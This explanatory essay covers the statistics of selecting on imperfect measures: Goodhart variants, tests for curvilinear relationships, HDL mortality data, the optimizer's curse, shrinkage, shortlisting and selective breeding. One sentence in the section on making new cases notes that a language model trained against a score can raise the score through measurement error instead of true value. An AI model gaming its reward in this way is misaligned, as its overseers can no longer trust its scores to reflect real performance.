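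Whether the relationship between X and Y is constant or changes at the extremes, the leader on X is usually not first on Y. In a bivariate normal distribution with ρ = 0.5, each SD of X adds half an SD to the expected Y. A variant could follow the same line up to +2 SD on X, then bend so that each further SD lowers the expected Y by half an SD. Only one person in 44 is past the bend, so the overall correlation falls only from 0.50 to 0.48. In a group of 1,000, the leader on X fails to lead on Y about 95.6 per cent of the time with the straight line and about 99.8 per cent with the bend. Someone who thought the two equally likely, and then learned that the leader on X was not first on Y, should raise the probability of a bend only from 50 to 51 per cent. Lewis was right that the pattern can arise without a hidden drawback, but it doesn't rule one out.

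Averages are far more informative. People more than 2.5 SDs above the mean on X have an average Y of about 1.4 if the line stays straight and 0.6 if it turns down at +2. A population of about 3,200 should contain 20 such people, and their average would have a standard error of about 0.2, which is small enough to tell the two apart. A plateau is harder to detect, because if the line went flat at +2 instead of turning down, the 20 people would average about 1.0, only two standard errors below the straight line.

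### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) draws a similar distinction for a proxy used to select for a goal. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score. The paper also calls this "tails come apart", citing Lewis's post. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches a region where the relationship between proxy and goal differs from the one observed in ordinary cases.

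"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" divides extremal Goodhart into two types. In model insufficiency, the true relationship is the same everywhere, but the selector has learned a simplified version that works only in the ordinary range. A straight line, for example, may fit a gentle curve well until selection moves far along it. In a regime change, the relationship itself is different beyond some point. Wind speed follows one pattern with height inside the lowest layer of the atmosphere and another above it.

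Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, uses basketball to illustrate both main categories, regressional and extremal. In the regressional example, a random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best player in the league, who is much shorter. The extremal example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", who needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his feet. His height came from a pituitary disorder, unlike that of ordinary tall men, so their basketball ability was no guide to his. According to the post, if the only problem is regressional, the option with the highest score is still the best choice, although its score overstates its value. If the problem is extremal, an option with a somewhat lower score may be better.

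Regressional Goodhart matches the constant relationship and extremal Goodhart the changing one, but only roughly, because the taxonomy classifies cases by what goes wrong and m(x) describes only the resulting shape. Heavy-tailed error is the clearest example of the difference. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of regressional Goodhart, the score is the goal plus a normal error. If the error is instead Laplace or Cauchy, the expected true value levels off or falls at high scores, as an earlier section showed, even though nothing about the goal or the error changes there. The advice to take the highest score can therefore fail even without extremal Goodhart in the sense of a new regime.

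A change in regime doesn't necessarily make high scores bad. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the goal equals the score plus a constant, and the constant changes above a threshold. If the constant falls by 3, so does the goal at the threshold. But the goal rises with the score at the same rate on both sides, so any case scoring more than 3 units above the threshold is better than every case below it.

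A mathematical example in *Goodhart Taxonomy* falls between the categories. It takes a bivariate normal distribution and removes every case outside a circle, which represents a limit on the possible combinations of X and Y. At ρ = 0.5 and a radius of 4 SDs, the average Y follows the usual line closely at first. It peaks at about 1.34 when X is near +3, then falls to zero at X = 4, where zero is the only Y the circle allows. The limit causes this bend, and fewer than one case in 1,000 lies beyond the peak.

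*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the distinction to that between interpolation (estimating within the range of the data) and extrapolation (estimating beyond it). The comparison explains well why extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate, but some relationships change within the range of the data, where a researcher can look for the change.

### Testing for a bend

The simplest method is to sort the cases into bands of X and plot each band's average Y with its standard error. To show that Y falls at high X, researchers have usually then fitted a quadratic, y = a + bx + cx², and reported an inverted U if c is significantly negative.

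Fitting a quadratic is an unreliable way to test whether a relationship reverses at the extremes. Simonsohn (2017) shows this in *Two-lines* with the curve y = log x, which rises more and more slowly but never falls. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best-fitting quadratic peaks at x = 0.8 and drops by 0.20 over the last fifth of the range, while log x rises by 0.22. A parabola is symmetrical, so one that bends enough to fit the ordinary cases may have to fall among the extreme ones even if the data don't. Collecting more data doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong curve more precise. In Simonsohn's simulations, the quadratic sometimes had a false-positive rate of 100 per cent. In other cases it would miss a real U-shape even in an infinite sample.

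Simonsohn instead proposes fitting one straight line to the low values of X and another to the high values. The relationship counts as U-shaped, or as an inverted U, only if the two slopes have opposite signs and are both statistically significant. The true curve need not consist of two lines, because each line only estimates the average slope over its range. For the same reason, the lines must not be forced to meet. That constraint, which the segmented regressions in the creativity studies impose, can produce many false positives in a test for a U shape.

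The difficult step is choosing where to split the data. An earlier version of the test, described on the research methods blog Data Colada, split them at the peak of the fitted quadratic. Simonsohn later found this to be the least powerful of the choices he compared. His replacement, the "Robin Hood" procedure, moves the split to strengthen the weaker line, which weakens the stronger one.

The choice of where to split the data matters a great deal when the bend is far from the mean. In the example with a bend at +2 SD, splitting at the mean gives an upper line that still rises by 0.41 SD of Y per SD of X, because so few people are past the bend. The test also detects only a change in the slope's sign. If the upper slope is not significant, the relationship may have flattened, or there may be too few cases to tell. For a suspected plateau, reporting the upper slope with its margin of error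 and comparing how well a straight line and a levelling curve fit is more useful.

A measurement ceiling can also bend the plot, in a direction that depends on which measure has the ceiling. If the true relationship is the straight line with ρ = 0.5 but no recorded Y can exceed +2 SD, moving from +3 to +4 on X raises the average recorded Y by only 0.31 instead of 0.50, so a constant benefit seems to fade. A ceiling at +2 on X instead makes the last point on the plot too high, because everyone at or above +2 gets the same top score and their average Y is 1.19, not the 1.00 that the line predicts for that score. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, which changes the relationship between recorded wind speed and damage. Counting the cases at or near the top score is a quick check for either kind of ceiling.

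Heavy-tailed error in X can also flatten the plot at the extremes. A second measurement of X with independent error helps detect this. If people with extreme first readings have ordinary second readings, their first readings were mostly error, and the plot is little use for learning about people who really are extreme.

Scatter that changes with X causes a different problem, because a group with a lower average but more varied results can produce most of the highest scorers, as in the earlier example of early stars and slow starters. Uneven scatter can also cause false positives in the two-lines test. After Simonsohn published the test, a reader, Yair Heller, found a case in which they occurred about 20 per cent of the time because the noise was greater where the true relationship was flat. Simonsohn's remedy was robust standard errors, which do not assume the same scatter everywhere.

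### HDL cholesterol and mortality

High-density lipoprotein (HDL) cholesterol is often called "good" cholesterol because people with more of it tend to have less heart disease. Madsen, Varbo and Nordestgaard (2017), in *Extreme high high-density lipoprotein cholesterol is paradoxically associated with high mortality*, followed 116,508 Danes and found that the benefit seemed to reverse at very high levels. Mortality was lowest at 73 mg/dL in men and 93 mg/dL in women. Men at 116 mg/dL or above died at about twice the rate of the men at lowest risk (95 per cent confidence interval 1.44 to 2.95 times). Women at 135 mg/dL or above died at 1.68 times the rate of the women at lowest risk.

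The death rates of separate bands also show the bend, so it is not a product of the quadratic fit. In *Associations between serum high-density lipoprotein cholesterol levels and cause-specific mortality*, Mørland, Magnus and colleagues (2023) found it again among 344,556 Norwegians, of whom 69,505 died over an average of 22 years, and separated the deaths by cause. The table gives death rates relative to people at 50–59 mg/dL, adjusted for age, sex, smoking, weight and other factors.

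| HDL (mg/dL) | People | All causes | Heart and circulation | Cancer | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 9,001 | 1.30 | 1.55 | 1.14 | 1.19 |
| 40–49 | 96,671 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 50–59 | 89,783 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 70–79 | 22,580 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.15 |
| 90–99 | 3,080 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.38 |
| 100 and over | 1,770 | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.26 | 1.68 |

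The U in the third column is the sum of differently shaped curves. As HDL rises, deaths from heart disease and stroke fall and then level off, while non-cardiovascular deaths climb. In the highest HDL band, 584 people died, roughly 150 more than expected from the reference rates. About 7 of the extra deaths were cardiovascular, nearly 40 were from cancer, and just over 100 were from other causes.

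The causes of death that rose most were alcoholic liver disease, other chronic liver disease, cancers of the mouth, oesophagus and liver, chronic lung disease, accidents and diabetes. All are more common among heavy drinkers, and experiments show that alcohol raises HDL. Mørland and colleagues therefore suspect that the highest band contains unusually many heavy drinkers. Like Wadlow's height, a very high HDL level may often have a different cause from a moderately high one. The figure of 1.68 fell to 1.50 when the researchers excluded people who were ill at the start and deaths in the first five years, so existing illness explains only part of the excess.

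Mørland and colleagues had no data on how much people drank, but Hu, Ouyang and Guan had this information for 20,381 Chinese adults with high blood pressure. Those with HDL of at least 90 died at 2.2 times the rate of people with moderate levels, but the association was significant only among current drinkers and absent among people who had never drunk. The alcohol explanation predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weak because only about 290 participants had such high HDL, and perhaps 20 of them died. *Extreme HDL-C associated increased mortality is explained by confounding* (2026), a presentation at Europe's main cardiology congress, also attributes the excess deaths to alcohol.

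Genetic studies give little support to the idea that HDL itself causes the harm. The review *HDL Cholesterol and Non-Cardiovascular Disease* found no evidence that genetically high HDL shortens life. *Sex-dependent associations of plasma high-density lipoprotein cholesterol and mortality risk* reports that, in two cohorts with 75,534 genotyped participants, adjusting for common HDL-raising variants barely changed the link between high HDL and death, so those variants do not explain it.

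The benefit at ordinary levels may not be causal either. According to *CANHEART*, people with one standard deviation more HDL have about 38 per cent lower odds of a heart attack in observational studies. When the extra HDL comes from genes, the reduction is about 7 per cent and not distinguishable from zero. Drugs that raise HDL have also mostly failed to prevent heart attacks.

Studies disagree about whether deaths from heart disease also rise at very high levels of HDL cholesterol. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied 429,759 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health database, and found a U-shape for deaths from ischaemic heart disease, with the lowest risk at 50–60 mg/dL in men and 58–74 mg/dL in women. This conflicts with the Norwegian result. A meta-analysis, *Association between extremely high-density lipoprotein cholesterol and adverse cardiovascular outcomes*, estimated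 a 14 per cent increase in cardiovascular deaths, but the confidence interval ranged from a 4 per cent decrease to a 35 per cent increase. The 15 per cent increase in deaths from all causes was clearer.

So average outcomes do get worse at high HDL, and a doctor or insurer would be wrong to assume that higher is always better. But the best current explanation is that many people with extremely high levels drink heavily, rather than that HDL becomes toxic.

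### Too much talent

The other disputed bend has largely disappeared under better tests. In 2014 Roderick Swaab and colleagues reported that star players help a team only up to a point. Association for Psychological Science's *Sports Teams May Lose Out From Having 'Too Much Talent'* describes their data from World Cup qualifying, ten NBA seasons and major-league baseball. In football and basketball the fitted quadratic rose and then fell, but in baseball, MDedge reports, the effect of talent never turned negative. Swaab and colleagues attributed the difference to stars competing for status, which they argued does more harm in sports where players have to coordinate closely.

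In *Never Too Much*, Gula, Vaci and colleagues (2021) reproduced the basketball result using 297 team seasons. They measured talent as the share of a team's players who ranked among the league's best, and success as the share of games won. The quadratic term was significant, and the curve peaked at a talent share of 0.52, within the observed range of 0.13 to 0.64. But only 27 teams were beyond the peak. Even if the curve is accurate, the share of games won would fall by only about 0.02 between the peak and the most talented team, or less than two games in an 82-game season.

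The two-lines test showed no downturn, because the upper line was flat. Gula and colleagues then extended the data to 64 seasons and 1,417 team seasons. The quadratic term was again significant, but the curve now peaked at a talent share of 0.62, with only 13 teams beyond it. The upper line now had a significant positive slope of 0.31, so a talent share 0.1 higher went with about two and a half more wins a season. In nearly every analysis, a curve that levels off without falling, usually a logarithm, described the data better than the quadratic. The downturn did not return when they changed the definition of a top player or added controls such as the previous season's results.

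This is strong evidence against a downturn within the range of real NBA teams, and good evidence that the benefit of extra talent shrinks. It is weaker evidence about cause, because the main measure of talent was a player's estimated contribution to wins, which may partly reflect playing for a good team. Long, Graf and Bilalić also conclude in *Never Too Much* that more talent leads to more success in football. Gula and colleagues suggest that much of the wider research on having "too much of a good thing" may contain the same statistical error. That is plausible wherever a quadratic is the only evidence, but each case needs its own test, and some bends, such as the one in the HDL data, hold up when tested.

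### Beyond the data

No test of this kind can settle what happens at values of X that nobody has observed. Gula and colleagues' longer dataset has no team with a talent share above 0.67, so predicting the results of a team made up entirely of top players means extrapolating. Between 0.67 and 1, the quadratic falls by 0.16 in the share of games won, while the upper line, if extended, rises by 0.10. The two predictions differ by about 21 wins a season. The quadratic failed within the data, but that does not show that the straight line is right outside them.

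To predict better, we need to know why X affects Y. If we know that a pituitary disorder causes extreme height, we have reason to expect trouble at 8'11", even if our data stop at seven feet. Knowing that alcohol raises HDL gives us reason to ask why a person's level is unusually high. For the team of stars, it helps to know, for example, that five players share one ball and only one can shoot at a time.

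## Choosing when the measure is imperfect

Someone who has to hire one applicant or fund one charity can be fairly sure that the option with the highest score isn't the best one. But as Lewis pointed out at the end of the post on diverging tails, they don't know which option is better, so the top scorer is still the best choice, just as a man of 6'11" is likely to be better at basketball than a man of 6'4". The chooser should just be less confident that the top scorer is really the best.

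Lewis's answer holds if expected true value keeps rising with the score and all the scores are equally reliable. Heavy-tailed error can break the first condition, as an earlier section showed. The second often fails in practice. For example, one charity's estimate may rest on a dozen trials and another's only on a chain of guesses.

### The optimizer's curse

Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. Suppose three options are all truly worth 0, and each is estimated with a normal error that has an SD of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a chooser who believes it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the average disappointment grows to about 2. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but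 because the options are equally good, the highest estimate is always the one with the highest error.

The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart, because errors then change the ranking less often. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. When the spacing equals one SD of error, the chooser finds the best option 73 per cent of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average (corrected from 0.22). At a spacing of three SDs, the figures are 98 per cent and 0.07.

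A short proof in the blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) shows that the surprise can't be pleasant on average, whatever the shape of the errors. Let k be the option with the highest score and m the one that is truly best. Then Sₖ is at least as high as Sₘ, and Vₖ is at most as high as Vₘ, so

Vₖ − Sₖ ≤ Vₘ − Sₘ.

The right-hand side averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. The left-hand side, which is the chooser's surprise, therefore averages zero or less.

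Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the error is in the forecast, not the decision. The error still matters to anyone who plans a budget around the forecast, and it does not cancel out over many decisions. Suppose a government compares two equally good programmes in each of 50 regions and picks the one with the higher estimated benefit. On average, it will overestimate the benefit by 0.56 standard deviations of the estimation error in each region, and by about 28 standard deviations in total.

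Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse. When everyone bids on the same prize, the bidder with the most optimistic estimate of its value tends to win and overpay. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review in which the average winning bid for a jar worth $8.00 was $10.01. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four earned some of the profit that theory predicted.

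### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with a prior, meaning what the chooser would expect of such an option before seeing its score. If true values and errors are both normal, the corrected estimate is

prior mean + α × (score − prior mean), where α = σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_E²).

Here σ_V is the SD of the true values and σ_E the SD of the errors. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls every score towards the prior mean. The multiplier α is the R² between score and true value, as in the trial example in the first section.

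titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, tried this on simulated charities. Their true effects averaged 0 lives saved per million dollars with an SD of 100, and the estimates had an error SD of 50. Among 30 charities, the top estimate was typically about 50 lives too high, an overestimate of roughly a quarter. Here α is 0.8, so an estimate of 250 lives shrinks to 200. After this correction, the winner's estimate was as likely to be too low as too high.

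The correction works because a shrunk estimate is the average true value of all options with that score. The shrunk estimates already use all the information in the scores, so picking the highest one adds no further bias. In the example with three worthless options, σ_V and α are both zero, so all three estimates shrink to 0, which is the true value of each option.

That result depends on having the right prior. A chooser who wrongly believed that the three options' true values had an SD of 1 would use an α of 0.5 and still be disappointed by about 0.42 on average. Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the right source for the prior is not obvious. One source is the scores themselves, since their variance is the sum of σ_V² and σ_E². In titotal's example, the scores have an SD of about 112, so anyone who knew that the errors had an SD of 50 could calculate that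 the true values have an SD of 100. But the size of the errors is often unknown too. A trial's standard error covers chance but leaves out mistaken assumptions and arithmetic errors.

Companies that run many similar experiments can learn both quantities more easily. Mudd and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that their form of shrinkage beat existing methods in simulations and on real data at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

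Another remedy, which needs no prior, is to take two independent measurements of every option, pick the winner on one and estimate its value from the other. Machine-learning developers do this when they choose a model on one set of data and report its accuracy on another. The estimate is unbiased, but the choice is worse because it uses only half the evidence. For example, if 30 options have true values with an SD of 1 and each measurement has an error SD of 1, the winner's expected value is 1.67 if the chooser averages the two measurements and 1.44 if the chooser picks on only one.

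The best correction depends on what the decision-maker wants, as *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows for randomized experiments. Someone who only has to choose among options that share a prior and are equally well measured needs no correction, because applying the same multiplier to every score doesn't change their order.

### When some options are measured less precisely

Shrinkage can change which option is the better choice when some estimates are more precise than others. Suppose a donor estimates that charity A saves 200 lives per million dollars, with an error SD of 50, and that charity B saves 400, with an error SD of 200. As in titotal's example, true effects average 0 with an SD of 100. Shrinkage multiplies A's estimate by 0.8 and B's by 0.2, giving 160 and 80. A is therefore the better choice even though its original estimate is half of B's, but there is about a one in five chance that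 B is actually better.

titotal simulated this situation with 15 well-evidenced charities and 15 speculative ones that were equally good on average. Picking the highest raw estimate meant picking a speculative charity 93 per cent of the time, and about 70 per cent of choices between the two types were wrong. Ignoring the speculative charities altogether saved nearly twice as many lives. Shrinking the estimates first did slightly better still.

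The true effects of speculative charities may also vary more, and α depends on the ratio of the two spreads. If the true effects of charities like B have an SD of 200 instead of 100, B's multiplier is 0.5 and its shrunk estimate is 200, which is higher than A's. B beats A once the SD exceeds about 163. The donor's decision therefore depends on how much good the best speculative charities could do, which donors are least able to measure. A commenter on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* suspects that this problem arises when donors compare research on AI safety with cash transfers, because they know much less about the effects of the research.

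GiveWell, which recommends charities, does not explicitly correct for the optimizer's curse. According to titotal, it believes that its close scrutiny of each charity already reduces the problem. It also discounts some weak evidence, multiplying the estimated benefit of deworming by 0.13 because that estimate rests mainly on follow-ups to a single experiment. titotal is not fully persuaded, because two charities can receive the same scrutiny and still differ greatly in uncertainty. But titotal warns that adding a second correction to the deworming figure would count the same problem twice. Charities that share a source of error need less correction, because an error common to all of them does not affect their ranking.

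The same arithmetic creates a fairness problem in hiring. Suppose two equally able groups of applicants, with ability measured in SDs from the mean, take a test. Its error SD is 0.5 for the first group and 1 for the second, perhaps because the second group takes it in a second language. If the employer accepts every raw score above 2, the second group passes more than twice as often (7.9 per cent against 3.7), but its passers have an average ability of 1.3, compared with 2.0 in the first group. If the employer shrinks the scores and accepts estimates above 1.5, the second group passes only about a third as often as the first. *Decision System Engineering* describes this reversal in general terms. Shrinkage gives the employer better hires, but able people in the second group lose out because the test measures their ability less accurately. A more accurate test for that group would help them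 and the employer.

### What a better measure is worth

To decide whether a better test is worth paying for, the employer needs to know how much it would improve the hires. If average Y rises in a straight line with X, the gain over choosing at random is

gain = ρ × (average X of those selected),

with both measures in SDs from the average. Multiplying by the SD of Y converts the gain into dollars or lives. When only the top scorer is selected, the gain is the leader's expected Y from an earlier section.

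Suppose an employer hires the top tenth of applicants on a test. Their scores average about 1.75 SDs above the mean. If scores correlate at 0.3 with job performance, these hires perform 0.53 SD better on average than random hires would. A test with a correlation of 0.5 would raise this to 0.88 SD. If one SD of performance is worth $20,000 a year, the better test adds about $7,000 per hire in the first year. Since the employer tests ten applicants for each hire, that would justify spending up to $700 more per applicant on testing.

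The gain is proportional to ρ, not R², so measures that explain little of the variance can still be useful. A test with an R² of 5 per cent has a ρ of 0.22, so it gives 22 per cent of the gain from a perfect measure. Gwern argues in *Common Selection Scenarios* that nobody can dismiss such a test without knowing how many candidates there are and what the outcome is worth.

The formula can also be used to compare improving the test with attracting more applicants. At ρ = 0.5, going from 100 applicants to 1,000 raises the top scorer's expected Y from 1.25 to 1.62. Keeping the 100 applicants and raising ρ to 0.65 would raise it by about as much.

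### Shortlisting before choosing

Accurate measures are often too expensive to use on everyone, so employers read 1,000 application forms and interview only a few of the applicants. They shortlist the top k on X and pick the best of those on Y. Nagaraja and David analysed this procedure both for a shortlist of fixed size and for one that is a fixed share of the applicants. The table gives approximate results for 1,000 applicants at ρ = 0.5, assuming the interview reveals Y exactly.

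| Shortlist (k) | Expected Y of the person chosen (SD) | Chance that the shortlist contains the best of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 4% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 21% |
| 50 | 3.0 | 49% |
| 100 | 3.1 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 100% |

Interviewing ten people gives about two thirds of the benefit of interviewing all 1,000. Going from 50 to 100 adds very little, because a shortlist of 50 misses the best applicant half the time but usually includes someone nearly as good. Joshi and Nagaraja (1995), in *Joint distribution of maxima of concomitants of subsets of order statistics*, show how to find the shortlist size, k, at which the best person on the shortlist comes close to the best of the whole group. An employer who insists on including the very best few needs a different calculation. Yeo and David published it in 1984, and *Selection using a dichotomized auxiliary variate* derives it in another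 way.

Engineers use the same idea to search among designs that they can only simulate roughly. *Ordinal Optimisation for Continuous Problems under Gaussian Noise* (Chin, Rowe and colleagues, 2019) studies the chance that a shortlist of m from n candidates contains at least one from the top share a of the population. This chance is at least 1 − (1 − a)^m, the chance for a random shortlist, and at most 1 − (1 − a)^n, the chance that the n candidates include one at all. For a shortlist of 10 from 100 and a target of the top 5 per cent, these limits are 40 and 99 per cent. With normal errors as variable as the true values, the chance is roughly 96 per cent. Even a rough measure is therefore enough to find a very good candidate, provided that engineers use a better one to make the final choice from the shortlist.

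Choosing a shortlist calls for different criteria from making the final choice. *Hitting the High Notes* (2020) describes a team of ten in which only the best score counts. Ten steady candidates have an expected best score of 1.1. Ten erratic candidates, each with a one in ten chance of scoring 10, have an expected best score above 6.5, even though their individual averages are lower.

For the same reason, a charity whose effect is uncertain can be worth investigating further. Suppose the donor has a third option, charity C, with the same precision as A and a shrunk estimate of 100, compared with 80 for B. If the donor could learn the true effects of two charities before giving, investigating A and B would raise the expected result from 160 lives to about 172, while investigating A and C would raise it to only about 166. B is more likely than C to turn out far better than A, and if it turns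 out worse, the donor can still fund A.

### Spreading resources over several options

Lewis tentatively suggested that when the ranking of charities is doubtful, donors might spread their money sooner than their estimates imply. The usual advice is to fund the best charity until its next dollar does less good than a dollar given to the second-best. Lewis's example of the best was the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets.

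Shrinkage supports this only under some conditions. Suppose two charities have estimates of 200 and 150 lives saved per million dollars, and each does less good per dollar as it receives more. A donor who takes the estimates at face value should start funding the second charity once the first's effect per dollar has fallen by 25 per cent. If the average charity saves 100 lives per million dollars and α is 0.5, the estimates shrink to 150 and 125, and the donor should switch after a fall of 17 per cent. But if the average charity saves no lives, the estimates shrink to 100 and 75, and the donor should still switch after a fall of 25 per cent.

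Without diminishing returns, spreading donations saves fewer lives in expectation. A donor with two million dollars can expect to save 320 lives by giving it all to A and 260 by splitting it between A and C. The split makes the result more predictable, reducing its SD from about 89 lives to 63. But a donor who only wants to save as many people as possible has no reason to give up 60 expected lives for that. Splitting the money between A and B is worse on both counts, with 240 lives expected and an SD of 100.

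Small grants can be a worthwhile way to learn which charity to fund later, if the donor can observe the results. Careers, which Lewis mentioned alongside charities, are harder to divide, since someone who works half-time in two professions may never become very good at either. But a person can shortlist several promising careers and try each briefly before committing to one.

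## Choosing among existing cases and making new ones

The employers and donors in the last section chose among options that already existed, and the formulas they used depend on this. In E[Y | X = x] = ρx, the case at x comes from the same population in which ρ was measured. Whatever makes X and Y correlate in ordinary cases therefore also applies to the extreme one, but it may not apply to a new case that someone creates.

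### How far drawing can reach

Random draws from a bell curve rarely produce very high values. Finding one case above +4 SD takes about 32,000 draws on average, and finding one above +6 SD takes about a billion. A case above +10 SD has a probability of 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴, so finding one takes about 1.3 × 10²³ draws. A computer checking a billion cases a second would need about four million years.

Roughly 120 billion people have ever lived. If their heights all followed one bell curve, the tallest would probably be about 6.8 standard deviations above the mean. Robert Wadlow's pituitary disorder made him nearly 13 standard deviations taller than today's American average, a height that chance variation along that curve would not have produced.

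A designer can make an extreme case instead of hoping to find one. A carpenter who wants a chair 10 standard deviations taller than average can cut longer legs. But the carpenter can't assume the new chair will have the other qualities that tall chairs usually have.

### What changes when someone makes the case

X and Y may be correlated only because a common cause, C, raises both. Suppose each SD of C adds √ρ SDs to both X and Y, which gives them a correlation of ρ. At ρ = 0.5, a case found at +10 SDs on X has an expected C of about +7.1 and an expected Y of +5. If someone sets X to +10 directly, C doesn't change, so the expected values of C and Y both stay at zero.

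Suppose a vocabulary test asks for the meanings of 40 words picked at random from a dictionary of 20,000. A school that admits pupils who know all 40 will get pupils who know most of the dictionary, because years of reading gave them both the score and the vocabulary. The school could instead admit a pupil who knows 20 of the words, and so probably about 10,000 in the dictionary, and teach the other 20. That pupil would also have a perfect score but would know only about 10,020 words. Drugs that raise HDL cholesterol may have mostly failed to prevent heart attacks for a similar reason.

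Intervening can also achieve more than the correlation implies. If doctors give the strongest drug to the sickest patients, those patients may recover no more often than others, even though the drug helps every one of them.

Making a new case may also move other traits away from their averages. In the equation Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²)Z, existing cases at any given level of X have an average Z of zero. Someone making a new case may lower Z by using up the resources it depends on, or may raise Z on purpose. The table shows what can happen to Y at ρ = 0.5.

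| How the case reached +10 on X | Expected Y |
|---|---|
| Someone found it in the population | +5 |
| Someone raised X, which affects Y directly | +5 |
| Someone raised X, which shares a cause with Y but does not affect it | 0 |
| Someone raised X, which affects Y directly, but this lowered Z to −6 | −0.2 |
| Someone raised X, which affects Y directly, and also raised Z to +5.8 | +10 |

In the last row, the two measures do not diverge at their extremes. Only about one case in 10³¹ would be above +10 on both by chance, but a designer who knows what Y depends on can try to make one.

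Finally, someone who makes a case can exploit errors in the measure. When true value (V) and error (E) vary equally, as in the trial example, a case found with a score of 10 has an expected V of 5. Now suppose someone can work to raise a case's score, and that adding a unit of V takes ten hours while adding a unit of E takes one. A person who wants only a high score will spend every hour on E and leave V at zero. This can't be predicted from the SDs of V and E, because they don't measure how hard each one is to change. This is one way extremal Goodhart can occur, and it can happen when a language model is trained against a score.

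### Breeding as repeated selection

Selective breeding falls between choosing and making. A breeder only picks among animals or plants that exist, but their offspring form a new population, from which the breeder picks again. The breeder's equation gives the gain from one round:

ΔX = h² × D.

D is the selection differential, or how far the chosen parents exceed the population's average. ΔX is how far their offspring exceed it. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variance that comes from breeding values, meaning the genetic effects that parents pass on to their offspring. Textbooks write the equation as R = h²S. The equation describes ordinary regression to the mean, with the breeding value as V, everything else that affects the trait as E, and h² as the R² between the trait and the breeding value.

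If breeders choose the top 5 per cent of plants as parents, those parents average 2.06 SDs above the population mean, according to the textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean*. With a heritability of 0.5, their offspring regress halfway to that mean and vary around a new one, 1.03 SDs higher. If the heritability and the SD stayed the same, ten generations of 1,000 plants each would raise the population's average above +10 SD. This would take 10,000 plants, whereas finding a single plant that extreme in the original population would take 10²³ draws.

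Other traits change along with the one the breeder selects. The correlated response is

ΔY = i × h_X × r_G × σ_GY,

where i is the selection differential in SDs, h_X is the square root of X's heritability, r_G is the correlation between the breeding values for X and Y, and σ_GY is the SD of the breeding values for Y. *Cost and accuracy of advanced breeding trial designs in apple* uses a version of this formula to predict how selecting apples by instrument readings would change the way they taste. Measured in SDs of breeding value, Y moves r_G units for each unit that X moves. This is E[Y | X = x] = ρx again, with the genetic correlation in place of the ordinary one.

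### A century of selecting maize

In 1896 C. G. Hopkins of the University of Illinois began selecting maize for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein. All four strains came from one variety, Burr's White, and researchers have usually kept about the best fifth of the ears they analysed in each generation. *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) reviews the results after more than 100 generations.

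The original maize averaged about 4.7 per cent oil, with an SD of about 0.4 percentage points. The high-oil strain reached 12 per cent by generation 40, nearly 18 SDs above the original average, after researchers had analysed roughly 4,000 ears. By about generation 100 it contained 22.4 per cent, more than 40 SDs above the original average. The low-oil strain stopped responding to selection when it had almost no oil left.

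Breeding can go so far because it brings together helpful gene variants that were scattered among many plants. Each plant carries two copies of every gene. If 200 genes have equal effects, and the helpful variant of each makes up 20 per cent of the copies in the population, close to Dudley's estimates for oil, then the average plant has 80 helpful copies out of 400, with an SD of 8. A plant with all 400 would be 40 SDs above average. The chance of drawing one at random is about 10⁻²⁸⁰, but breeders could assemble one over many generations.

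The correlated responses were less regular. Over the first 70 generations, protein rose from 10.9 to about 15 per cent in the high-oil strain and by about as much in the low-oil strain. A constant genetic correlation would have moved protein in opposite directions in the two strains. Starch was easier to predict because it had a strong negative correlation with protein, as expected when both are shares of the same kernel, and it fell as protein rose.

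The high-protein strain also shows how selection can raise a measure, here protein content, without an equal gain in what it stands for, the grain's nutritional value. Most of the strain's extra protein consists of zeins, which lack lysine, a nutrient that people and many animals must get from food. *Proteome balancing of the maize seed for higher nutritional value* reports that the strain has relatively less lysine than normal maize.

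### More milk and lower fertility

American Holstein cows gave 79 per cent more milk a year in 2004 than in 1964, but took about 30 days longer to conceive. In *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle*, Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues (2019) could rule out better feeding or harder-working cows as the cause of both changes. The University of Minnesota had kept one line of Holsteins unselected since 1964, under the same management as a line it selected for milk. Milk yield and fertility stayed the same in the unselected line. In the selected line, milk yield rose and fertility fell, both at a nearly constant rate.

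Such a loss can be almost invisible in a fixed herd. Weller, Gershoni and Ezra (2022), in *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production*, estimated a genetic correlation of −0.38 between milk protein and fertility in Israeli Holsteins. The heritabilities were about 0.4 and 0.05, and the environmental correlation was close to zero. These figures imply a correlation of only about −0.05 between the traits as measured in the cows, so the best protein producer among 1,000 cows would be expected to be just 0.17 SD below average in fertility. But if breeders raised protein by five SDs of breeding value and ignored fertility, they would lower fertility by 1.9 SDs of breeding value.

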